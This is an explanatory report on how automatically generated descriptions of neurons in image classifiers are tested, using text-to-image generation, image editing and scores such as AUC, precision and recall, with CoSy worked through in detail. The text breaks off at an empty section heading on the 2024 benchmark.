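# Testing vision neuron descriptions with generated and edited images

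## What a neuron description is and why it needs a test

A neuron description is a short text, such as "bus wheels", describing what one internal component of an image model responds to. Researchers use these descriptions to find the components with which a classifier recognises a school bus, for example, or to check whether a model trained on images in which all faces were blurred still has a face detector. Because networks have thousands of these components, software now writes most of the descriptions, and some are wrong. One way to catch the errors is to make new images that show what the description names and measure how strongly the component responds.

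### From an image to one number

An image model computes in layers. In a convolutional network, the kind of model most of this work started with, each layer consists of channels. Each channel slides one small filter over the previous layer's output, producing a grid of numbers called an activation map. The values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. For a photograph of a bus, the map of a channel that matches wheels would have two patches of high values near the bottom and values near zero almost everywhere else.

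A test needs one number per image, and the usual way to get it is to average the map. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a method for testing descriptions with generated images, write the average as

a(x) = (1 / (w · h)) · Σ y(k, l)

where y(k, l) is the value of the map at position (k, l) for image x, and the sum runs over all w · h positions. The result is the activation. Averaging (or "pooling") loses information. Take a map of 7 by 7 positions. If four positions hold the value 10 and the other 45 hold zero, the activation is 40/49, about 0.8. A map with 0.8 at every position has the same activation. So the number does not tell where the response was, and it mixes strength with extent: a wheel that fills the frame can score higher than the same wheel across the street.

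In this report, a unit is any component whose output for an image is summarized by a single number. Averaged channels are the most common kind, and many papers call them neurons. A classifier's score for one class is also a unit, and it is convenient because its correct description, the name of the class, is known in advance. A more recent kind is the feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a long list of values, most of which are zero for any one image.

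### Where descriptions come from

Most methods begin by running the network over a large set of photographs and recording the unit's activation on each. One family then captions the photographs that activate the unit most. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), takes the top 15 images, marks the regions where the unit responded, and describes what those regions share, using a captioning model trained on human descriptions of such regions. To avoid generic phrases, it favours captions that are probable for these regions but improbable for units in general. For example, one unit in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them, and MILAN should produce a description like "grass near animals". The other family matches words to activations. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that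 place images and texts in a common space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. CLIP scores every photograph against each of 20,000 common English words, and the unit is assigned the word whose scores best match the unit's activations on the same photographs. Plain cosine similarity measured this match poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit, so Oikarinen and Weng chose a measure that gives more weight to strongly activating images.

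A description of a classifier's output unit can be checked against the class that the unit scores. On 267 output units of a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name 58% of the time. Network Dissection, an older method that compares activation maps with hand-labelled image regions, did so 44% of the time with the same vocabulary. Hidden units have no known correct description to check against. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect, rated its descriptions of 500 randomly chosen hidden units a good match in 65.5% of cases on average, so about one in three lacked a good description even by their own estimate.

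### Why the text is a hypothesis

The top-activating images are a very small and unusual sample. In a set of 50,000 photographs, the size of the standard ImageNet validation set, 15 images are 0.03%. Kopf and colleagues object that such images show only the top end of the unit's activations and may misrepresent how it responds to all the others. A unit can also respond strongly to several quite different things. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune cite a face unit that responded to human and lion faces, and warn that the top nine images may show only one of the kinds of thing a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal Distill, describes a unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. MILAN's label for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes did not mention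 the cupcakes.

Even a complete set of the images that most activate a unit would leave a second problem, because things in photographs appear together. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, noted that perhaps only part of an input drives a unit, and that one cannot easily find out which part by looking. Captions in *Feature Visualization* raise this question about particular units, such as whether one responds to baseballs or stripes, and another to clouds or fluffiness. Automatic methods have the same problem. MILAN, for example, sometimes describes the surroundings of the highlighted regions instead of the regions themselves. Unsurprisingly, methods disagree. For one unit that Kopf and colleagues show, four methods gave four markedly different descriptions. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model propose and revise descriptions,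 prints its labels next to those of two earlier methods, and some of the labels for the same unit are still unrelated.

Suppose a unit's 15 top images all show city buses from the side, and a captioning model describes the unit as "bus wheels". Each photograph also contains a long flat panel, a row of windows and a strip of asphalt, any of which could drive the activation. More photographs of the same sort won't settle which feature matters, because buses nearly always stand on wheels and on roads. A text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written prompts, can separate these features by generating images such as a bus wheel leaning against a white wall or a bus body on a workshop lift with its wheels off.

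Suppose the unit's activation is about 6 on the bus photographs and 0.5 on random pictures. If the lone wheel brings it to 5.5 and the wheelless body only to 0.7, "bus wheels" has passed the test. If the results are reversed, the unit responds to something about the body, and the description includes wheels only because they are in every bus photograph. If each picture gives about 3, wheels matter but the description leaves something out. A researcher can also use an editing program to remove the wheels from one of the 15 photographs, leaving the street, light and camera angle unchanged, and compare the unit's activation before and after.

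### Images made for a unit

Experimenters made images to test what a cell responds to long before there were artificial networks to test. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals circular light and dark spots, but the cells did not fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that in 1958 they were sliding a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument when a cell went off "like a machine gun". They guessed that the edge of the slide had cast a thin shadow on the eye. The cell fired only while the shadow's angle stayed within a narrow range, and this selectivity for orientation became the guiding idea of their later work. A unit tested with generated images may also respond to a part of the image that nobody intended as the stimulus.

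With an artificial network there is no need to guess at stimuli, because one can calculate how each pixel should change to raise a unit's activation. Erhan and colleagues called this activation maximisation. It looks for the image x* that solves

x* = arg max a(x), with the overall size ‖x‖ of the image held fixed.

The program starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, and repeats until the activation stops growing. On small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern. On larger classifiers, an image optimised for the class "bell pepper" can activate that unit strongly and be classified as a bell pepper, while a person sees only coloured static. Researchers therefore added constraints,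 called priors, to push the search towards natural-looking pictures. For instance, they penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image a little at every step.

The strongest prior is another network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator that turns a code, a list of numbers, into a realistic picture, and left the pixels alone. They optimised the code, y, so that the picture G(y) activated the unit, subject to a small penalty on the size of the code:

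ŷ = arg max [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ], with λ = 0.005.

The pictures are recognisable, and the paper argues that they can resolve confounds. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the grass matters. If an image synthesised for the lawn-mower unit contains grass, as the paper's did, we can be more confident that the unit has learned that context. But the generator was trained on ImageNet, where mowers stand on lawns, so the grass could come from the generator. *Feature Visualization* describes this trade-off in general. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but yield strange pictures, while a learned prior yields photorealistic ones in which it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the prior. Any test that relies on a modern image generator has the same problem.

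Text-to-image models made it possible to test a neuron description by generating images from its text, without reference to the unit, and then measuring the unit's activation. The test is useful because the activation may turn out to be low. Activation maximisation instead searches for an image that activates the unit, and a person then describes that image. Because the search continues until the unit responds, the high activation is not evidence for one wording over another. Some later methods steer a diffusion model by the unit's activation. These belong with activation maximisation, even though their images look like those in a description test.

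*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied the text-first approach to neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. It captioned the images that most and least activated each neuron, derived a verbal hypothesis for that neuron, and generated new images from the hypothesis. In V4, these images drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with roughly 10% for random images. The responses came from digital twins, models that predict how a recorded neuron would react to an image, so the result depends on how well those predictions hold for synthetic images.

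### How generators and editors make their pictures

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix random noise of a randomly chosen strength into each of a very large number of captioned pictures, and adjust a network until it can predict the added noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise, then estimates the noise with the network and subtracts part of the estimate, typically 20 to 50 times. The broad layout settles in the early steps and the fine texture in the last ones. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt, which is how a test obtains fifty images of one concept. Flow models, a newer and related type, learn the direction that leads from noise to picture, but they also work step by step from a random start.

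Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion XL, which Kopf and colleagues use, work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The decoder can garble very small details and leave faint textures that a viewer would never notice but a unit might respond to.

The prompt goes through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers, and the denoising network takes these as an extra input at every step. On its own this has a rather weak effect, so the program usually makes two noise estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

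estimate = without + g · (with − without)

The number g is the guidance strength. At g = 1 the program uses only the estimate made with the prompt, and common settings are several times higher. Raising g makes the images follow the prompt more closely, but also makes them more alike, with harsher colours and contrast. A set of strongly guided images is therefore more uniform and stereotyped than a set of photographs of the same thing.

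The procedure doesn't check the finished picture against the prompt. The network has learned which pictures go with which captions, and it fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with what usually appears there. A prompt for a bus wheel may well also produce the bus and the road. Negation is even less reliable because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. For example, "a bus without wheels" tends to produce a bus with wheels. The generated images can therefore contain the same confound that the test was meant to remove.

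Editing avoids part of this by starting from an existing photograph. In inpainting, the user supplies the photograph, a mask over the area to change, and a prompt for what should appear there. The program generates new content inside the mask and keeps the original outside it, so the change stays local. But if the mask covers the wheels and misses their shadows, the shadows remain. And since the model fits the new content to its surroundings, it is likely to fill a gap under a bus with another wheel.

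Instruction-based editing needs no mask. A model trained on before-and-after examples of edits takes the photograph and a command such as "remove the wheels", then regenerates the entire image. It can adjust the shadows without being told to, but it can also shift the colours, sharpen the background or redraw the windows, and any of these changes might lower the unit's activation. A control edit with the same tool that leaves the wheels in place, such as one that changes only the destination sign, measures how much editing alone changes the activation.

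## Turning a description into predictions that can fail

A description such as "bus" can't be judged right or wrong until someone decides which images count as showing a bus and how the unit should respond to them. People can mean different things when they call a description correct, and the same description may be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

Researchers who describe a unit as detecting a concept, such as buses, usually mean that images showing the concept are sufficient to activate the unit. To test this, a researcher collects or generates pictures of buses and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on unrelated images. The prediction fails if the buses activate the unit no more than the unrelated images do.

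Necessity means that the activation depends on the concept. To test this for a unit described as detecting buses, the researcher starts with photographs of buses that activate the unit, removes the bus from each one, and measures the activation again. The researcher also measures the activation after a control edit that leaves the bus in place. The prediction fails if removing the bus lowers the activation no more than the control edit does.

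Specificity means that things outside the description do not activate the unit, even if they look like a bus or usually appear near one. The test images show trucks, trams or bus stops without a bus. They should activate the unit about as much as the comparison images do, and much less than images of buses do. A truck that activates the unit as strongly as a bus refutes the prediction.

### A wheel unit with the label "bus"

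Suppose a unit responds to wheels, but a captioning model called it "bus" because most of its top-activating images happened to show buses. Its activations could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| City bus from the side | 5.8 |
| The same photograph without the bus | 0.6 |
| The same photograph with a different destination sign | 5.6 |
| City bus from the front, no wheels visible | 0.9 |
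| Truck from the side | 5.7 |
| Bicycle against a wall | 4.9 |
| Loose wheel on a white floor | 5.5 |
| Empty bus stop | 0.5 |
| Random photographs, on average | 0.5 |

The label "bus" would pass a sufficiency test, because a text-to-image model prompted with "a photo of a bus" will mostly produce whole vehicles at an angle that shows the wheels. A few front views would score low, but among fifty pictures they would look like noise.

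The description "bus" would also pass a necessity test. Removing the bus lowers the activation from 5.8 to 0.6, while the control edit lowers it only to 5.6. But removing the bus also removes its wheels, and a researcher who has only the word "bus" to go on has no reason to remove them separately.

A specificity test can expose the error only if it includes a well-chosen neighbour. The empty bus stop gives 0.5, as it should if the label were right. The truck gives 5.7, which might lead someone to widen the label to "large vehicles". The bicycle shows that size doesn't matter, and the loose wheel shows that the vehicle doesn't matter either.

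### What generated images leave out

Images generated from a description test only whether the described content is sufficient to activate the unit. The prompt "bus" produces pictures of buses, so the measurements show how the unit responds when a bus is present. The unit could also respond to bicycles, prams and office chairs, and the test would miss this because the sample contains none of them.

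The comparison images are of limited help. If 1% of ordinary photographs show wheels but no bus, a set of 50 comparison images has about a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.99^50). If the set does contain one, it adds only one high value among 50. A set of 5,000 would contain about 50 such photographs, but they would still make up 1% of the set and barely change the average. Someone would have to look at the images with high values to notice what they have in common.

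"Necessary" can refer to one image or to all images. If removing the bus from a photograph lowers the activation, then something in the edited region was necessary in that photograph. The claim about all images is that only buses activate the unit, and a single bicycle that activates it refutes that claim. For the unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, removing the dog will lower the activation in every dog photograph, but these edits will never reveal the response to cupcakes.

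To test the claim about all images, the researcher runs the unit over a large and varied set of photographs, picks out those that activate it, and counts how many show the concept. This can refute the claim but can't prove it, since the set may lack something else that would activate the unit.

### Rare concepts

A unit fires when its activation passes a chosen threshold. If a concept is rare, a unit can fire on most photographs that show it, yet most of its firings can be on photographs that don't. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, and the unit fires on 80% of the photographs that show it and 1% of the others. In 100,000 photographs, the unit fires on 80 of the 100 that show the concept and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 80 of its 1,079 firings, about 7%, are on the concept.

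If the concept appeared in 10% of photographs and the unit behaved as before, the share would be 90%. A sufficiency test on generated images would give about 80% in both cases, because the researcher chooses how many concept images to include.

The share of firings that a description accounts for also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is raised until the unit fires on 40% of the concept photographs and 0.01% of the others, the 100,000 photographs yield 40 firings on the concept and about 10 elsewhere, so the same description now accounts for 80% of the firings. A description can fit a unit's strongest responses and explain few of the weaker ones, which are more numerous.

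### All and only

The strictest reading of a description rules out errors in both directions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked it out for neurons in language models, but it carries over to images. They read a description E as the claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that E covers. In symbols, for every input q in a test set,

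a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ E

where a(q) is the activation and E is the set of inputs that fit the description. A Type I error is an input that fits the description but does not activate the neuron. A Type II error is an input that activates the neuron without fitting the description. Two ratios express how often each occurs:

precision = inputs that fit and activate / inputs that fit

recall = inputs that fit and activate / inputs that activate

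In the rare-concept example, precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.07. Their harmonic mean, the F1-score, is 0.14. Precision measures sufficiency, and recall measures necessity over all images.

Huang and colleagues applied this to an earlier project in which GPT-4 had written explanations for 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which its researchers took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest responses. To look for Type I errors, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each into a sentence. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked the model whether these fit the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of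 the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

Such explanations could score above 0.8 because the original score came from ten text excerpts per neuron, the five that activated it most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one excerpt out of a thousand, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the score will almost never reveal the mistake. Testing the neuron on sentences written to contain "2001" reveals it immediately. Image generators make the same kind of test possible for vision neurons, since they can produce fifty pictures of something that rarely occurs in a dataset. To find the other kind of error, Huang and colleagues had to go back to existing text.

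They also found that many explanations were too vague to test. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", which could cover almost anything. "Bus" is also vague, though less so. A tester has to decide before looking at the activations whether it covers minibuses, toy buses and the inside of a bus. Otherwise, any failure can be explained away as a matter of definition.

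A neuron that meets the criterion perfectly may still play no part in the network's decisions. Huang and colleagues tested this separately by replacing neurons' activations with those from other inputs and observing the output. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the model's behaviour about as much as doing so for randomly chosen neurons. The tests in this section concern only what makes a neuron respond.

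### Which scores detect a wrong description

Precision and recall are two of many ways to score a description, and papers have often picked one without giving a reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 scores into one framework, NeuronEval, and checks which of them can distinguish a correct description from an incorrect one. The framework represents any test by a list a of the unit's activations and a list c of concept labels, each with one entry per image. A label is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Every score is then a function s(a, c). In a test with generated images, c is 1 for the images made from the description and 0 for the comparison images.

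Their motivating example is a unit that responds to pets, with six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow, but its precision is a perfect 1, because every dog activates the unit. "Animal" is too broad, but its recall is a perfect 1, because everything that activates the unit is an animal. This counts against a very common check, which is to ask people whether a unit's top-activating images fit the description. The check measures recall alone, so "animal" would pass it easily. (Some papers call the same quantity precision, because they treat the unit as a classifier of the concept instead of treating the description as a prediction of the unit. The two names then change places.)

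Two sanity checks generalise the example. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s in the correct labels to 0s, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random 1s until their number doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as passing if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran the checks on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

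| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |

The first five passed. Intersection over union is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The last two, AUC and mean activation difference, failed the missing labels test, and they are the scores that tests with generated images normally use. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen concept image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen comparison image. The mean activation difference is the average activation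 on the concept images minus the average on the comparison images, usually divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the comparison images, though Oikarinen and colleagues tested it without that division. Their paper lists this AUC as "Inverse AUC" and uses "AUC" for a version with the roles of a and c reversed, which fails the extra labels test instead.

The reason is again that concepts are rare. If a unit fires on exactly the 0.1% of images that show its concept, and half of those images have the wrong label, the other half still score higher than nearly every comparison image. The mislabelled images make up 0.05% of the comparison set, so their ties with the correctly labelled ones lower the AUC only from 1 to 0.99975. If the concept appeared in half of all images, the same mistake would lower the AUC by about 0.17. In the rare-concept example, the AUC based only on whether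 the unit fired is 0.895 (the average of 0.80 and 0.99), whether the concept accounts for 7% or 90% of its firings.

A high AUC does not show that a description covers everything the unit responds to. For a wheel unit, "city bus" can score as well as "wheel". This insensitivity is useful with generated images, because the comparison images are usually unchecked photographs, some of which may contain the concept. A score that reacted strongly to these missing labels would be too low for a correct description. Because AUC can miss incomplete coverage, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend pairing such scores with a measure of coverage. One option is to estimate precision from generated images and recall from photographs, as Huang and colleagues did with text, and combine them into an F1-score. Another is to have a second model judge which comparison images show the concept.

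Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of unit and description above incorrect ones, using units whose correct description they knew, mostly output units. Correlation did best with 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 for AUC and 0.70 for the mean activation difference. The paper acknowledges that hidden units may differ from output units. A score can also pass both sanity checks and still be unsafe to use, as cosine similarity did. Its ranking collapsed when they added a constant 1 to every activation, a change that has no functional importance in a hidden layer.

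### Units that call for other predictions

So far the description has named one concept and the unit has responded to it or not. Many units don't fit this pattern.

An accurate description of a unit that responds to unrelated things is a list, such as "dog faces or cupcakes". Sufficiency then has to hold for each item separately. If a researcher mixes 25 dogs with 25 cupcakes and the unit responds only to dogs, its average response will still be far above its response to the comparison images. If the unit responds to both but the description is only "dog faces", the description is incomplete, and AUC does not detect this kind of error.

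Other units respond to a combination, such as "grass near animals". Testing this description requires four sets of images: grass with animals, grass alone, animals alone, and neither. Only the first set should activate the unit. A researcher who generated only that set could not tell whether the unit responds to the combination, to grass, or to animals, since all three descriptions fit every picture.

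Some descriptions imply an order. If a unit is described as responding more strongly to larger wheels, then small, medium and large wheels should produce rising activations. Equal activations would refute this prediction even if all three were high. Reducing activations to "fires" and "does not fire" discards this information. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is why scores that use the full range of activations did somewhat better in their comparison.

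A concept can also lower a unit's activation. This is easy to miss because many networks apply ReLU after each layer, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A unit that the concept suppresses and a unit that it doesn't affect can then both output zero. To detect suppression, researchers have to measure the value before ReLU, or add the concept to an image that already activates the unit and check whether the activation drops.

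Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied how common such suppression is. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A network can build such a unit from a negative connection to a detector of the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or a constant. In a small demonstration, they trained a two-layer network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. All the images also contained red and blue pixels. One output became positive when there was no green pixel and negative when there was. The image patches that activated this output most showed only the other colours, so they did not reveal that green mattered.

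In networks trained on ImageNet, a 48-by-48-pixel patch was pasted into a random corner of each of the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. The patches came from image regions that activated the channel least. Patches from random regions served as the control, since any pasted patch produces unnatural edges. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 on the original images, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. In ResNet-50, the values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and in 615 of 768 units of a vision transformer. It was much weaker in the middle layers of ResNet-50 than in the last.

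Part of the drop probably comes from averaging. A patch that gives strongly negative values in its own corner lowers the channel's average even if the response to the rest of the image stays the same. The experiment shows that certain patterns lower a channel's average, but not how much they weaken its response to a dog elsewhere in the image.

The patterns that suppressed a channel often depicted something closely related to what activated it. One channel that mattered for recognising Border Collies responded to features of that breed and was least active for features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and other channels had several unrelated suppressing patterns. Pasting in eight least-activating patches for an image's most important channel changed the predicted class 84% of the time, against 8% for random patches, but such patches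 also add evidence for other classes. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only changes that raised no channel's activation, the predicted class changed 8.2% of the time with least-activating patches and 3.5% with random ones.

An earlier method describes a unit by finding a logical formula that matches where the unit is active, and these formulas can include "not". Hesse and colleagues pasted patches of the concepts after "not" into images, and these lowered activations no more than random patches did. "Border Collie, not Leonberger" can therefore mean either that Leonbergers have no effect on the unit or that they suppress it. If they have no effect, a picture of a Leonberger should give about the same activation as the comparison images. If they suppress the unit, adding a Leonberger to a photograph that activates it should lower the activation more than adding a neutral object does. A prompt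 such as "a Border Collie without a Leonberger" tests neither reading, since text-to-image models handle negation badly.

Some units, like the green-pixel output, are active unless a concept appears. Pictures containing green would give that output an AUC near 0, while an unrelated concept would give about 0.5. A researcher who looks only for high values would wrongly discard "green" as unrelated to the unit.

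## Generating images from a description and scoring the unit's response

The best-known sufficiency test with generated images is CoSy (Concept Synthesis), which Kopf and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. It assumes that a good description names something that strongly activates the unit. Later papers have used CoSy unchanged or modified parts of it, so readers need to know how it works to understand most published scores of this kind.

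### The procedure

The test takes a unit, a description, a text-to-image model and a set of ordinary photographs. Suppose a method has described a unit as "bus wheels", and the network learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The test then runs like this:

1. Insert the description into a prompt template, giving "realistic photo of a close up of bus wheels". For networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the template is "photo of" followed by the description. (Kopf and colleagues settled on these after comparing five templates.)
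2. Generate 50 images from the prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, each from a different random start.
3. Run the 50 images through the network and average the unit's activation map for each one.
4. Do the same with the comparison images. CoSy uses the validation photographs of the dataset that trained the network, which for ImageNet means 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class.
5. Compute a score from the two lists of activations.

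The comparison photographs need only one pass through the network, because that pass gives the activations of every unit in the layer. The prompt for the generated images depends only on the description, so if two methods give a unit the same description, their scores can differ only because of the random starts used to generate the images.

Kopf and colleagues compute two scores. Write a for an activation on a comparison image and b for an activation on a generated image, with n comparison images and m generated ones. The AUC counts the pairs in which the generated image wins:

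AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n · m)

With 50 generated images and 50,000 photographs there are 2.5 million pairs. The mean activation difference is

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the comparison activations, √( Σ (a − mean of a)² / (n − 1) ). It gives the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations of the unit's response to ordinary photographs.

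### Both scores by hand

Take four generated images of bus wheels and five comparison photographs, with these invented activations:

| Images | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from "bus wheels" | 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 | 1.25 |
| Comparison photographs | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |

There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The images at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 score higher than all five photographs, which accounts for 15 pairs. The image at 0.7 scores higher than four photographs and lower than the one at 0.8, which adds 4 more. So the AUC is 19/20, or 0.95.

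The comparison activations deviate from their mean by −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations add up to 0.16. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2. The mean activation difference is (1.25 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 3.75.

If the highest generated image had an activation of 9.9 instead of 1.9, the mean activation difference would rise to 13.75. The AUC would stay at 0.95, because that image's activation was already higher than that of every image it was compared with. Kopf and colleagues report both scores because the AUC is robust to outliers and the mean activation difference measures how strongly the images activate the unit.

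A wrong description, say "flowers", might give activations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.525 and the mean activation difference only 0.125. The generated image has the higher activation in 9 of the 20 pairs, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.45. But three pairs are ties, which the formula counts as losses. Many statistics programs count a tie as half a win, which would give 10.5/20, or 0.525. The convention hardly matters for a unit whose activations are all slightly different, but it matters a great deal for sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most images. If such a feature is zero on all generated and comparison images, the formula gives an AUC of 0, while the half-win convention gives 0.5.

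### The check on units with a known concept

A score is only useful if correct descriptions get high values and wrong ones get low values. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, whose correct description is the class name. In each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they scored 50 output units, once with images of the unit's own class and once with images of a randomly chosen class.

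| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The averages are about as far apart as possible. These output units also responded slightly more to generated images than to photographs of the same class, but Kopf and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter here.

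The comparison set of 50,000 photographs includes 50 of the target class, so Kopf and colleagues repeated the check without them. The AUC for true labels did not change, which makes sense because 50 photographs out of 50,000 can lower it by at most 0.001. The mean activation difference rose from 6.46 to 6.59 in ResNet18 and from 13.12 to 14.7 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The removed photographs had some of the highest activations in the set, so without them the standard deviation in the denominator is smaller.

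The spread around the averages is more informative than the averages. In ResNet18, the AUC for random labels had a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one wrong label in seven scores above 0.7. Sampling noise doesn't explain this spread, since the AUC would vary by only about 0.04 for 50 unrelated photographs drawn at random. The spread is larger because 50 images of one concept resemble each other, so they raise or lower the unit's activation together. Images of a laptop will all activate a "desk" unit somewhat, and 500 of them would give about the same result as 50. An AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is therefore weak evidence that its description is right, even though it is well above chance and based on dozens of images.

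The true labels in ResNet18 had a mean AUC of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, at least one of the 50 correct labels must have scored below about 0.7 to produce this spread. The cause could be a class name with two meanings, such as "crane", which is both a bird and a machine in ImageNet. The generator may draw the wrong one. So the test sometimes rejects a correct description even under the easiest conditions.

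### Random seeds and computing time

Generating the images again produces different pictures, which might change the score. Kopf and colleagues measured how much the score varied for six randomly chosen output units of ResNet18, using 10 random seeds to generate the images. The AUC averaged 0.9984, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 across seeds. The score varied most for "beer bottle", the class whose images were least alike, with an AUC of 0.9919 and a standard deviation of 0.0038.

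This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because all six labels are correct and all six scores are nearly 1, so the images could change considerably without moving the AUC. The mean activation difference has no upper limit and would have been more sensitive, but the check covered only the AUC. It also left out descriptions with middling scores, for which one set of images might show the described concept and another might not. *LINE* points out a related problem in the published code, which skips any concept that already has images and does not reset the random number generator between concepts. Scoring the same descriptions in a different order therefore changes the images and the scores.

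Generating the images takes nearly all the time. On three Tesla V100S graphics processors, Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to make 50 images for each of three prompts. At that rate, the 150 descriptions their benchmark scores per network would take about 10 hours, and one description for each of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of ResNet50 would take between five and six days. *LINE*, which also uses Stable Diffusion XL, spent 88% of its running time generating images and less than 0.5% running the network under study.

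### What output units leave untested

Researchers want descriptions of hidden units, and the check on output units says little about several things that matter there.

An output unit produces a single number rather than an activation map, so the check did not test the averaging in step 3, which favours concepts that fill the frame. The prompt template asks for a close-up, so a channel that responds to wheels may score higher on generated wheels than it ever does on wheels in street photographs. A channel that responds to a background can score lower on generated images than on photographs, because a close-up leaves little room for the background.

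The correct description of an output unit names something a person can photograph, and text-to-image models were trained on many pictures of most such things. A hidden unit may instead respond to a curved boundary between a dark and a light area. A correct description of this unit could still get a low score because the generator draws the boundary badly. The check on output units cannot measure how often this happens.

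Kopf and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, so most were far from correct. For a "school bus" unit, a random class is more likely to be a breed of dog than a vehicle. Methods that describe units make subtler mistakes, such as "minivan" or "yellow vehicle". The check shows that CoSy can separate "school bus" from "pug", which is much easier than separating it from "minivan". Near misses would be easy to test on the same output units by using the labels of neighbouring classes. The large spread in scores for random labels suggests that many near misses would score high.

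Finally, training pushes an output unit to respond to one class, but it doesn't push a hidden unit to respond to only one kind of thing. A hidden unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes would score well with either description.

### The 2024 benchmark

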